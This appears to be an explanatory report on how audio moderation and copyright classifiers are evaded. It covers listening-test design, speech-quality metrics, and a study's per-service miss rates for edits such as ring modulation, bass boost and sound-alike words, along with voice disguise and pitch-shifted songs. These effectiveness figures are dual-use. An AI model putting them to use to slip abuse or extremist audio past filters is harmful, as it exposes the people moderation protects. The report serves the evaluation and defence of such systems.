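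Qin and colleagues tested whether people could hear the alteration, rather than whether they understood the speech. They recruited 80 people online, told them to wear headphones and gave each 20 comparisons from one of three tasks. They removed three people who got obvious check questions wrong. The tasks also included clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

| Task | Unaltered control | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
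|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked out the original from a pair | 50% (chance) | 66% | 82% |
| Judged a pair identical | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The masked attack was far harder to hear, and someone who heard only the altered clip would probably not suspect it. But it was not quite imperceptible by the strict definition, because listeners who could compare the two versions picked the original two times out of three.

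The attack lost most of this advantage when it was made to work in simulated rooms. Listeners heard noise in 83% of those masked clips, compared with 6% of the clean ones. In the first study, they had heard noise in 19% of the clean clips, and the researchers suspect that obviously noisy examples made clean speech sound cleaner by comparison. None of the three tasks required listeners to report what the speaker had said. That hardly matters when people barely notice the change, but it means the intelligibility of the noisier clips was not tested.

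### What the usual scores measure

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so most papers report scores that a program can calculate. One such score, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), does not depend on where the change falls, so noise under a loud vowel counts the same as noise in a silence. In Schönherr and colleagues' tests, the attack that could exceed the hearing threshold by 20 dB had an SNR of 21.8 dB, while the one with no such allowance had 19.4 dB. The first attack therefore added less noise relative to the speech, but listeners gave the second a slightly higher average rating. That difference in ratings could be chance.

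PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), designed for telephone speech, compares an altered recording with the original and predicts how people would rate its quality. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, approved it in 2001 and deleted it as out of date on 5 January 2024, in favour of a newer standard, P.863. Researchers still use PESQ to compare their results with older ones, as Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) explain in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They add that it does not apply to music, which rules it out for many tests of copyright matching.

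PESQ is also unreliable when a program has optimised the sound to score well on it. *The PESQetarian* (2024) warns that training a speech-enhancement network on PESQ can produce artificial distortions that PESQ was not designed to penalise. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026) recommends checking several measures and, ideally, a large group of listeners. The same caution applies to attacks that use a quality score in their search.

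STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) is a more direct measure of whether people can recover the words. It splits the original and the altered recording into frequency bands, tracks how the loudness of each band rises and falls, and correlates these patterns between the two recordings over short stretches. A score near 1 means the patterns closely match. Because STOI compares the recordings moment by moment, a harmless change of speed lowers the score, just as it lowers SNR.

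*An Objective Intelligibility Metric Evaluation on Spanish Speech* (López-Espejo and Jensen, 2026) compared STOI with the answers of 26 native speakers who listened to sentences in bus-station noise. Some clips were unprocessed, and one of two noise-removal networks had cleaned up the rest. Across all conditions, STOI's ranking nearly matched the listeners', with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that agreement came from noise level, since more noise lowers both STOI and intelligibility. At a fixed SNR of 10 dB, STOI ranked the unprocessed speech and the two networks' outputs in exactly the opposite order to the listeners. A random ranking of three items would do that one time in six, but the researchers cite earlier work with similar reversals.

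One of the networks made very noisy speech much harder to understand, although ESTOI, an extended version of STOI, generally predicted an improvement. That network generates new speech instead of filtering the recording, and the researchers suspect that it sometimes invents sounds. Such scores may also be misleading for attacks that rebuild a recording with a vocoder, such as Liao and colleagues' attack. The transcriptions that ten volunteers made of those clips are much stronger evidence than a STOI score would be.

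STOI does worse on unusual distortions. *French Listening Tests for the Assessment of Intelligibility, Quality, and Identity* (2025) used speech recorded with microphones that pick up vibrations through the body, and found a correlation of only 0.52 between STOI and measured intelligibility. *From the perspective of perceptual speech quality* (2025) studied how noise in different frequency bands affects listeners. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.20 for STOI, 0.45 for PESQ and 0.87 for ESTOI, but the ratings were of quality, which STOI is not designed to predict. Nafez and colleagues' recordings at 27 dB had a STOI of 0.97 and a PESQ of 3.0. These scores suggest clear speech with some audible noise, but they can't replace a transcription test.

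Some newer measures use a neural network to predict ratings from the altered sound alone, without comparing it to the original. They did worse than most of the older measures in López-Espejo and Jensen's tests, partly because they hadn't been trained on Spanish. An attacker can also fool them. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes perturbations that change the predicted quality, and a test in which 35 people judged whether pairs of clips differed.

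A mean opinion score is the average of listeners' ratings, usually of quality on a scale from 1 to 5. It measures what listeners think of the sound, so it can be low for a crackling clip that everyone understands. It also depends on the scale and the other clips in the test.

The word error rate of human transcripts directly measures how well listeners recover the words, but it gives every word equal weight. A listener who misses "you" in a five-word insult has the same 20% error rate as one who hears "idiot" as "idea", though only the second mistake is likely to matter for moderation.

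### Quiet on paper and audible in practice

Some papers don't test their altered audio on listeners and only limit the size of the change. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested whether the usual limits work. They computed universal perturbations against a model that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left", as well as unknown words and silence. Each perturbation had to work on any recording from one category.

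Earlier papers had treated a change as acceptable if its peak was at least 32 dB below the peak of the speech, or at most about one-fortieth as high. Apart from clips of silence, between 89% and 99% of the altered clips met that limit. In the experiment, 18 people each labelled 12 clips and rated how natural they sounded. They also did six trials in which they heard the original and the altered version, then a third clip that matched one of the two, and had to say which one it matched.

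Listeners labeled 102 of 106 altered clips correctly, and 101 of 110 clean ones. But people could hear the change in most of the recordings. When asked whether a third clip matched the original or the altered version, they were right in 97.2% of trials with quiet recordings, 91.7% with medium ones and 55.6% with loud ones, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. There were only 36 trials at each level, so the true rate for loud recordings could be anywhere from 38% to 72%. Listeners also rated 65.5% of the clean clips as free of obvious artificial noise, compared with 33% of the altered ones.

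The usual limit fails here because it compares only the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the original clip. A spoken command fills only part of a one-second clip, and the perturbation continues through the quiet before and after it, where there is little speech to mask it. Vadillo and Santana propose measuring the change separately in the spoken part and in the background. When they measured average levels this way, the perturbation exceeded the 32 dB limit in the background of most clips.

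An expanded version of the experiment, with 36 listeners, appeared in *Computers & Security* in 2022. It reached the same conclusion about the usual measures, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021).

*SirenAttack* (2019) found a similar result. Online listeners chose the right command for 93.5% of clean clips and 92.0% of altered ones, and nobody chose the attacker's target label. In both experiments, though, people chose from a short list of words, which is easier than understanding free speech.

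### Usable instead of inaudible

Zhang and colleagues aim only to keep the altered recording usable, not to make the changes inaudible. They acknowledge that people can hear the added noise, which they compare to the noise of a café or a street. Their attack targets speech tokenizers, which turn speech into units a language model can process. It alters the speech so that several public speech encoders at once represent it differently from the original, and it penalizes noise above the masking threshold.

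Volunteers rated the altered speech 3.01 for quality and 4.32 for content. The researchers treat 3 as the boundary of acceptable quality, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.73 to 3.29, so the true quality score may be on either side. Their scale also starts at 0, so its midpoint is 2.5 instead of the usual 3. The content score has a more serious weakness because the questionnaire displayed the sentence while people listened, and someone who can read the words may follow speech they could not have transcribed. That score is also based on only four altered sentences.

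The attack shows why a speech recogniser is a risky substitute for listeners. On English clips from many speakers, it raised the average word error rate of nine recognisers from 2.6% to 81.9%. For Whisper, whose encoder the researchers had used to compute the attack, the rate rose from 0.9% to 125.9% (extra words can push it above 100%). An intelligibility check using Whisper would therefore have rejected clips that fooled the model and that people rated highly for content. Using a different recogniser would only partly solve this, because the attack transferred to all nine. Recognisers can also overestimate intelligibility by using context to guess words that a listener would miss.

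Whether an attack should be inaudible depends on what it is for. A hidden command to a phone may fail if the owner notices something odd, but an insult in voice chat still works with a lot of audible hiss. Requiring inaudibility would therefore exclude many of the failures that matter for moderation. But inaudible changes are easier to evaluate, because if people can't tell two recordings apart, the correct label must be the same for both. An evaluator who accepts audible changes has to test directly whether people still understand the words and whether the label still applies.

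### A minimum listening test

A basic test of intelligibility needs five things.

1. Blind presentation. Listeners don't know which clips are altered, and they never see the text. Each person hears only one version of a sentence, because the clean version would give away the words. The order is random. López-Espejo and Jensen let people set a comfortable volume at the start and played each clip once, which also suits live voice chat better than unlimited replays.

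2. Transcription. People type what they hear and can answer "don't know" instead of guessing. The evaluator reports the word error rate and, separately, how often listeners caught the words that decide the label.

3. Labelling. After the transcription, the same people assign the clip to a category under the platform's rules. This order matters, because a question about insults would hint at what to listen for. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, likewise saved their hints for last. They asked 25 people per clip whether they noticed anything abnormal, then whether they heard words, and only then which of eight phrases was hidden in the sound.

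4. Unaltered controls. Clean clips show how many mistakes people make anyway, which was one word in eight for Schönherr and colleagues. If the attack rebuilds the speech, the test also needs clips that went through the same vocoder without the attack. A few easy clips identify people who aren't paying attention.

5. Agreement between listeners. Several people judge every clip, and the evaluator reports how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

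κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two listeners agree on 90% of the labels, and each calls 80% of the clips abusive. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so κ is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. Low agreement on the clean clips suggests that the labeling rules are unclear. If agreement drops only on the altered clips, the edit may have damaged the words or the tone.

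The evaluator then has to combine the listeners' answers with the model's, clip by clip. If an attack fools the classifier on 80% of the test clips and listeners understand 80% of the same set, the share of clips that both fool the classifier and stay intelligible could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The loudest changes may well fool the model and also keep listeners from understanding the clip, and two separate averages would not show this overlap.

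## What do users do to get past audio classifiers, and how often does it work?

Shifting the pitch of an abusive clip rarely got it past the two English-language moderation services that Wang and colleagues tested. It fooled one service in 4.4% of cases and the other in 1.1%. Tuesday's player used a voice changer because friends said a higher pitch gets past the filter, which was mostly wrong for these services. Ring modulation, an effect that makes a voice sound metallic, fooled them in 84.8% and 75.0% of cases. The study ran the same set of edits against five commercial services, and how to interpret the results depends on where the edits came from and what the researchers applied them to.

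### Where the list of edits came from

Wang and colleagues started with 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili, chosen because they seemed to have been altered. Twenty annotators who knew English and Chinese judged whether each clip was toxic, whether someone had altered it on purpose to get past moderation, and how. The researchers took the most common answer, and 1,603 clips passed this check. These came from the four platforms in similar numbers, and 54% were in English.

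The annotators could not really know the answer to the second question, because a squeaky voice in a gaming video sounds the same whether the uploader is trying to fool a filter, is trying to get a laugh, or always talks that way. Platforms face the same problem. In *Audio Falsely Moderated*, a thread on Roblox's developer forum, one commenter says moderators are especially strict with silent files because people usually upload them to get round the checks, but a developer in the thread wanted silent audio for a game's sound system.

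The collection has other weaknesses as evidence about users. The paper describes the 2,000 clips in one place as recordings from real users, and in another as a mixture of real recordings and everyday text messages converted to synthetic speech, without giving the proportions. The converted messages may show how people disguise words, but not how they alter sound. The 80% pass rate does not measure how common evasion is, because the researchers went looking for altered clips. They do not report running the 1,603 clips through any moderation service. They used the collection as a source of ideas for edits.

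They drew 14 kinds of edit from it, in three families:

- Basic signal changes alter the speed, pitch, volume or stereo position of a clip, or add noise or repeated fragments.
- Compound effects combine several basic changes. They are compression, ring modulation, bass boost, tremolo, distortion, echo and reverb.
- Changes of wording or fluency replace an offensive word with one that sounds like it, or break up an insult with pauses and repeated syllables.

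Each edit becomes a metamorphic test, which changes an input in a way that should not change the right answer and checks whether the model's answer changes. This avoids a lot of labelling, since the original insult's label is reused for the altered version. But the method only works if the edit does not change the correct label.

To check this, three annotators rated 2,000 of the 22,071 altered clips that the researchers generated. They heard one clip at a time, in shuffled order, without its original. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clips averaged 4.91 for being toxic, 4.29 for being recognisable and 4.07 for resembling what real users do. Agreement between the annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.83.

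Those scores are high, but no listener typed out what they heard, and the published averages combine all the edits. If every edit were equally common in the sample, ring modulation could have scored only 2 for recognisability while the other 13 edits averaged 4.47, and the overall average would still be 4.29. Separate ratings for each edit would have been much more informative, because the most effective edits are also among those that damage the sound most.

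### Error rates by edit and system

In the main test, the researchers edited the synthetic clips that each system had already flagged. The table shows the percentage of flagged insults and abuse that each system missed after the edit. The research model is a public classifier that the researchers ran themselves.

| Edit | Gladia (English) | AssemblyAI (English) | Baidu (Chinese) | NextData (Chinese) | Research model (English) |
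|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo panning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Added noise | 7.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 18.1 |
| Speed change | 3.8 | 1.1 | 36.0 | 24.6 | 54.3 |
| Pitch shift | 4.4 | 1.1 | 26.7 | 3.1 | 40.4 |
| Sound-alike words | 46.2 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 16.7 | 28.7 |
| Distortion | 21.5 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 3.3 | 26.6 |
| Reverb | 73.4 | 21.6 | 34.9 | 21.9 | 12.8 |
| Bass boost | 79.7 | 38.6 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 96.8 |
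| Ring modulation | 84.8 | 75.0 | 44.2 | 96.9 | 58.5 |

Averaged over all edits and categories, the error rates were 16.7% for NextData, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% for Baidu, 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent, which the researchers tested only on pornography and spam. The averages are a poor measure of how safe a service is, because a user needs only one edit that works. Every system in the table that was tested on insults missed at least three-quarters of them under its worst edit.

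The most effective edit differs from one system to another, though. Distortion got every insult and every spam message past Baidu, but almost no insults past NextData. Baidu's failure was so uniform that it looks more like a technical fault than difficulty making out the words. Baidu also missed half of the insults altered by panning, which only moves the voice towards the left or right speaker. That could happen if the service reads only one stereo channel, but the researchers could not see inside it.

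The rates exclude clips that each service missed before anyone edited them. Gladia missed 21 of the 100 abusive clips in their original form. Pitch shifting added three or four more, so about 24 or 25 in 100 would get through, assuming that the edit never makes Gladia catch a clip it had missed. Most players who got a message through with pitch shifting would therefore have succeeded in their normal voice. Such advice may spread because players see that the message went through but not that it would have done so anyway. With ring modulation, about 88 in 100 would get through, most of them because of the effect.

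AssemblyAI missed 66 of 88 ring-modulated clips. Even with so few clips, its true error rate is probably between 65% and 83%, far above the 1% or 2% for pitch shifts. But the gap between 46.2% and 40.4% for sound-alike words is small enough that it could easily be chance.

The spam results for Tencent are even less reliable. The paper lists 33 starting clips for that test, but error rates such as 7.7%, 23.1% and 61.5% match 1/13, 3/13 and 8/13, which suggests that the researchers used 13. Ring modulation got every clip past Tencent's classifier, but with so few clips, the true success rate could be as low as 75%.

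All the test speech was synthetic, which could bias the results in either direction. Synthetic speech is clear and steady, with no background noise, so a service may correctly classify edited speech that it would get wrong if it were recorded on a cheap headset. But a program applied the effects, and a person talking live might use them less consistently.

### Why pitch shifts fail where ring modulation works

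If a service transcribes speech and then filters the text, an edit can get past the filter by making the recogniser mistranscribe the speech, or by changing the words themselves so that a correct transcript looks harmless.

Pitch shifting does not work very well. Developers train recognisers on men, women and children, whose voices differ in pitch by far more than half an octave, so the training data already covers somewhat higher or lower voices. It also covers moderate noise. Panning has no effect if the service mixes both stereo channels into one before transcription.

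Ring modulation produces something that recognisers rarely meet in training. The effect multiplies the recording by a steady tone, and multiplying two waves with frequencies f and g gives two new waves, at their difference and their sum:

cos(2πft) · cos(2πgt) = ½ cos(2π(f − g)t) + ½ cos(2π(f + g)t)

Suppose a vowel has components at 200, 400 and 600 Hz, and the tone is at 90 Hz. The output has components at 110, 290, 310, 490, 510 and 690 Hz, and none at the original frequencies. It sounds metallic because its components, unlike those of a natural voice, are not whole multiples of its pitch. The peaks of energy that distinguish one vowel from another also split and move. Listeners can often still follow the voice from its rhythm and context, but a recogniser that has learned where those peaks normally lie may produce the wrong words.

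Sound-alike words can get past a text filter even when the speech recogniser transcribes them correctly. If someone says "sheet" in place of the swear word it resembles, a good recogniser writes "sheet", and the filter finds nothing wrong. Adding "sheet" to the list of banned words would catch the trick but also flag ordinary uses of the word. Because the speaker has changed the word on purpose, only the insult has to stay intelligible, and listeners work out the intended word from context.

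The English version of this test also included changes of accent, which Wang and colleagues used to get a similar effect. Part of the 46.2% and 40.4% may therefore come from synthetic accented speech that the recognisers transcribed incorrectly. The same failure would be an ordinary error for someone who always speaks with that accent.

The research model has the opposite weaknesses to the two English services. It missed 40.4% of the pitch-shifted clips, about ten times Gladia's rate, but only 28.7% of the clips with sound-alike words. Wang and colleagues later retrained Roblox's classifier, which scores the sound directly. If that is also the model in the table, it could explain the reversal, because such a model can respond to pitch and does not depend on the spelling of a transcript. All of this is inferred from error rates, and comparing the transcripts before and after each edit would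 test it.

The two English services also differ in ways that their general design cannot explain. Tremolo, a slow wobble in volume, fooled Gladia on 70.9% of abusive clips and AssemblyAI on 8.0%. Reverb fooled Gladia on 73.4% and AssemblyAI on 21.6%. If both services transcribe first, AssemblyAI probably has the more robust speech recogniser, though its users could still try sound-alike words.

### Users' edits against computed attacks

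Wang and colleagues also compared the users' edits with four established attacks on research models. On the English model, the two white-box attacks, PGD and FGSM, succeeded in 90.5% and 79.1% of cases. The users' edits succeeded in 57.2%, ahead of two black-box attacks, Boundary Attack (35.0%) and ZOO (10.5%). On a Chinese model, PGD succeeded in 88.5% of cases, FGSM in 85.6% and the users' edits in 41.4%.

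The researchers conclude that their method finds more errors with fewer queries than black-box attacks do, but the comparison is too uneven to rank the methods with much confidence.

The gradient attacks could make large changes, up to 0.1 per sample, though the paper describes this as too small to affect human recognition. On a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, speech often has a typical amplitude of about 0.1. An FGSM change at the full limit would then have the same power as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB), about 500 times what Nafez and colleagues allowed at 27 dB. If the researchers applied the limit after normalising the audio to a standard deviation of 1, the ratio would be 20 dB instead. The attacks may also have succeeded with smaller changes. But the paper reports no listening test for these clips, so the 90.5% may include speech that people could not understand either.

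The black-box attacks had the opposite problem. Their low scores mostly reflect how few queries or iterations they were given. ZOO estimates the gradient using two queries for each audio sample, but it used an average of only 24.8 queries per clip, enough to cover 12 of the 16,000 samples in a second of speech. Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered input that already fools the model and gradually brings it closer to the original. This normally takes thousands of queries, but the attack was run for only ten iterations.

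The 57.2% figure for the users' edits counts one query per clip, but somebody who doesn't know which edit works will have to try several. It also doesn't match the study's detailed results, where the research model's average error rate across the edits is about a third on abuse and about half on pornography. The comparison must have used a different selection of clips or edits.

The researchers also set the strength of each edit with a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings, and say only that they did this for robustness and consistency. If the search favoured settings that fooled the classifiers, the results partly reflect everyday edits selected by testing many against the model. A user who turns on an effect at its default setting might succeed less often.

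Despite these doubts, a user would still gain little from computing a gradient, at least against the research classifier. A single bass boost, applied without any knowledge of the model, got 96.8% of abusive clips past it.

### Is voice harder to disguise than text?

Some people in the moderation business expect evasion to be rare in speech. In *Winning the toxicity arms race*, Pappas argues that voice chat is the only medium where moderators can win outright. Pappas runs Modulate, which sells the voice moderation system ToxMod, so this is a vendor's opinion, but it is still worth addressing.

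In text chat, people get past simple filters by replacing letters with numbers, misspelling words on purpose and putting punctuation between letters, and readers still understand them easily. Pappas argues that speech has no real equivalent. Mispronouncing a slur or pausing in the middle of it makes the speaker harder for everyone to understand, and a troll wants to be understood. Any disguise that gets an insult past the system therefore also hides it from the victim. On this view, moderation systems still make mistakes, but they make them equally for all players, and nobody can learn to cause them.

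The pitch-shift results for the English services fit this argument fairly well. So does one result in Chinese, where breaking up insults with pauses and repeated syllables never got them past NextData. But the same trick got 31.4% of insults past Baidu, and sound-alike words got past both English services more than 40% of the time. People understand sound-alikes from context, as they do misspellings. Pappas also considers only what speakers can do with their mouths, but software can add ring modulation or reverb to a voice on its way to the chat.

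The claim about equal mistakes is also doubtful. A recogniser that handles some accents worse than others makes more errors for some players, and a player can fake an accent.

Pappas supports the argument anecdotally, saying that whenever ToxMod launches in a new game, a few trolls test it and Modulate quickly catches them. But a company that looks for trolls with its own detector won't see the ones who evade it. Wang and colleagues didn't test ToxMod, so their results don't refute the claim about that product, but they do show that the general argument fails for several of its competitors.

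Evasion is easier to study in text than in audio because failed attempts stay visible. Roblox replaces blocked text with a row of hash signs, and *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) used these rows to find users whom the filter had often blocked, then examined the surrounding messages for rewordings. A new spelling after a block is good evidence that the user meant to evade the filter. Voice clips seldom come with a record of earlier blocks, so it is harder to tell whether an odd accent is deliberate.

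Even in text, disguising a word doesn't prove that the filter would have caught the plain version. Zhao, in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, analysed more than 200,000 film-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels, whose creators change words in their Chinese captions to avoid the moderation they believe is in place. People can't inspect the system, so some of their beliefs about it will be wrong, like the one about the voice changer.

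### Sped-up songs and renamed recordings

There is a longer record of people deliberately editing audio to get past copyright matching systems. These systems compare an upload with a catalogue of known recordings, and the uploader wants the song to stay recognisable to listeners without being matched.

In 2011 Joseph Plazak collected 100 lyric videos that YouTube users had posted, ten for each of ten hit songs, and compared them with the official recordings. The pitch or tempo was different in 42 of them (Plazak, 2016, *Transpositions Within User-Posted YouTube Lyric Videos*). Most of the pitch changes were a single semitone, about 6% in frequency, which many listeners would not notice without hearing the original. A few uploaders wrote that they had changed the audio to avoid copyright trouble.

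When Plazak repeated the exercise in 2015, only 24 of 100 videos had such changes, but the changes were larger. Every pitch shift was upward, by as much as four semitones. Some uploaders stated that they had sped the song up by 25%, which would let a listener recover the original. Plazak compares this to encryption that YouTube's matching system cannot decode.

These counts measure how often people alter songs, but they are weak evidence of whether the alterations get past detection. Plazak could find only videos that were still online, so failed evasions were missing. The unaltered videos had not necessarily escaped detection, because a copyright owner can leave a matched video up and collect the advertising money. The uploaders' motive is also uncertain in most cases. Yim (2016), in *Commentary on "Transpositions within user-posted YouTube lyric videos"*, replied that people may change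 pitch and tempo because listeners enjoy the result.

That objection has become stronger since sped-up and slowed-down songs became popular. Pex, a company that sells music identification, found that 38.03% of the songs it identified on TikTok in 2023 had an altered speed or pitch, up from 24.55% in 2022 (Mills, 2024, *The state of modified audio*). Pex counts any change of at least 1% in speed or one cent (a hundredth of a semitone) in pitch, so some of these songs would sound unaltered to almost anyone.

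In its *Modified audio spotlight*, Pex counted 783,305 altered copies of the hit songs it was tracking and estimated that most identification systems would miss about 100,000 of them, or 13%. Pex has a commercial reason to make its competitors look weak, but this rough estimate still implies that they could catch most altered copies.

Other tricks leave the song unaltered and exploit how a platform links videos to songs. *Sound ID fraud on TikTok* (Moriarty, 2024), also written for Pex, describes a video that plays Dua Lipa's "Houdini" loudly, with a second song almost inaudible at the start. TikTok links each video to one sound, and it had linked this one to the quiet song. A recogniser could have identified "Houdini", but its rights holders would still have received nothing.

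The record company Universal alleged something similar on a far larger scale. In November 2024, it and two other companies sued the distributor Believe for at least $500 million, accusing it of supplying streaming services with sped-up copies of famous recordings under names such as "Kendrik Laamar" and "Llady Gaga". Believe denied the claims. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Believe settle lawsuit that alleged 'industrial-scale' copyright infringement*, the parties settled in April 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on whether the copies were deliberate evasions.

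Supporters of banned groups use the same techniques. Karo, Divon and Hallinan, in *The TikTok Caliphate*, spent the first half of 2024 training a TikTok account's recommendations to find videos supporting ISIS and al-Qaeda. They found the groups' chants with altered pitch or tempo, or with autotune added, and one al-Qaeda chant was titled "Contains: My Love". These edits make the recordings harder to match. They also resemble the popular "slowed and reverb" style, which helps the recordings blend in with ordinary videos.

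Karo and colleagues bookmarked more than 300 videos that used this and other disguises. By October 2025, only 25 were still available. TikTok or the uploaders may have deleted the rest, so the researchers draw no conclusion about how well any technique worked.

Uploaders may not need to edit the audio at all. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, searched TikTok for the names of al-Qaeda and ISIS ideologues over three days in June and found 55 videos with more than 1.1 million views (*The original sounds of terrorist leaders*). In 60% of them, the speech was available as an "original sound", which other users can attach to their own videos, and users had added these sounds to 230 more videos. Because people who hide a recording from a filter don't usually leave the speaker's name easy to search for, many of these uploads probably succeeded because nothing was checking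 the audio, or because the check failed on unaltered sound.

### Speakers who change their own voice

Some people disguise their voices without software. *Perceptual Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Voice Disguise by Age Modification*, a 2018 study, lists methods such as speaking through a handkerchief, holding a pencil in the mouth, pinching the nose, whispering and putting on a foreign accent. They usually want to hide who is speaking from both people and machines. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of the evidence on voices as identification, cites work in Mandarin in which whispering made speakers harder for both people and machines to recognise. The words may stay clear in such a recording, but if listeners can't tell who is talking either, the machine hasn't really missed something that people can hear. The review adds that speakers can't change every aspect of their voice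 equally well.

A speaker's gender is much easier for a machine to infer. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) found that a classifier with several unaltered recordings of each speaker could infer it almost perfectly. To hide it, a speaker could add a computed perturbation to the recording or speak differently. In *Beyond Neural-on-Neural Approaches to Speaker Gender Protection* (2023), van Bemmel, Liu and colleagues tried both methods and called the second "vocal adversaries".

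Their computed perturbations worked very well against WavLM, the model they were made for. Ten steps of PGD, which moved no sample by more than 0.005, cut the accuracy of WavLM-based classifiers from 97–99% to 3–6%. That limit is far smaller than the one in Wang and colleagues' comparison. But the perturbations had almost no effect on a much simpler classifier that used ten standard voice measurements, such as average pitch and loudness. Its accuracy was 87.6% on the original recordings and stayed between 87% and 88% on the altered ones. The perturbations changed what WavLM responds to but barely changed the pitch of the voice.

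For the vocal adversaries, one man and one woman read a passage from a children's novel in twenty different ways. The WavLM classifiers still identified both speakers correctly every time when they spoke in a robotic monotone. Whispering fooled the simple classifier, presumably because a whisper has no pitch to measure, but the WavLM classifiers were right at least 94% of the time.

The most successful voice was "overly happy", high-pitched with a broad smile. It lowered the accuracy of the WavLM classifiers to between 56% and 71%, and that of a simple classifier that uses 35 measurements to 50%. The classifiers still labelled the woman's voice correctly every time, but they often mistook the man for a woman. The WavLM classifiers identified him correctly in only 13% to 42% of cases.

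Speaking in a happy voice also made the man harder to transcribe. The speech recogniser DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate of 31% on his normal voice and 51% on his happy one, while the woman's rose only from 35% to 39%. The rates were high throughout, partly because the story contains unusual words. Van Bemmel and colleagues did not ask listeners to transcribe the recordings, and a happy voice that an older recogniser transcribes badly may still be clear to a person. The experiment had only one speaker of each sex, so it shows that an untrained person can sometimes fool both kinds of classifier just by talking differently, but not how many people could.

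## How do adversarial examples differ from user-made evasions?

Van Bemmel and colleagues hid speakers' gender from a classifier by computing perturbations and, separately, by asking the speakers to change their voices, for example by sounding happy. Many researchers would call only the computed perturbations adversarial examples. Another common definition also includes the happy voice, because the speaker adopted it to make a classifier fail.

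### Two definitions that overlap

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) define adversarial examples narrowly, by distance. A model's error set contains every input that the model gets wrong. An adversarial example is an input in that set that lies within a small distance of an ordinary input with the same correct label.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broad definition from earlier work by Goodfellow. An adversarial example is any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", regardless of the size of the change. Justin Gilmer co-wrote both papers, six months apart, so the two definitions reflect different research questions more than a split in the field.

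Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. A ring-modulated insult fits the broad definition but differs far too much from the original recording to fit the narrow one. The narrow definition doesn't require an adversary, because the error near the original recording exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and a little microphone noise could trigger it.

Gilmer and colleagues object to how papers on defences use the narrow definition. In most of these papers the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly, a rule that few real attackers have any reason to follow. They propose describing attackers by what they are free to submit:

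- An indistinguishable perturbation starts from a given input, and people must not be able to detect the change.
- A content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given input, but the attacker may change anything that leaves the content intact. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has this freedom.
- A non-suspicious input can be anything that seems real to the people present, such as a television advert that contains a hidden command for a voice assistant.
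- A content-constrained input can be anything that delivers a required message. Email spam is the oldest example.
- An unconstrained input can be anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation, but found no convincing example. Subtlety can still help an attacker by making an attack easier to deny or slower to discover. But people who watch a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping or footage filmed off a television screen.

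Voice chat differs a little, because the target of an insult is not on the speaker's side and can report it. Making the perturbation inaudible would not prevent this, since the target is reporting the insult itself. The player also has more freedom than the pirate, who has to show a particular match, because the player can try a different insult if the first one is blocked.

The same paper suggests a more practical distinction, based on whether the attacker's procedure depends on the defender's model. On this view, an adversarial example comes from a search against the model's output and a user-made evasion does not, however loud or quiet the change is. A procedure that does not depend on the model, such as a voice changer, produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. The voice changer makes the same squeaky sound after the platform retrains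 its classifier, while a program like Wednesday's would compute a different hiss each time the model changed.

### What attackers are known to do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who attack working systems mostly use simple tricks. The project grew out of a July 2022 seminar where industry participants kept saying that "real attackers guess".

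The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages (NIST's summary of the study gives 4,600). The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found the cropping, masking and blurring that NIST describes, which attackers have used for decades.

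They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Counting queries, as most research does, therefore leaves out the time people spend on an attack. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, of which three gave any cost in money and none counted human effort.

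Attackers can also learn less from a deployed system than from a model in a laboratory. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block activity on a large scale, including attacks that depend on many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The final decision combines the layers and comes with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell how the model itself responded.

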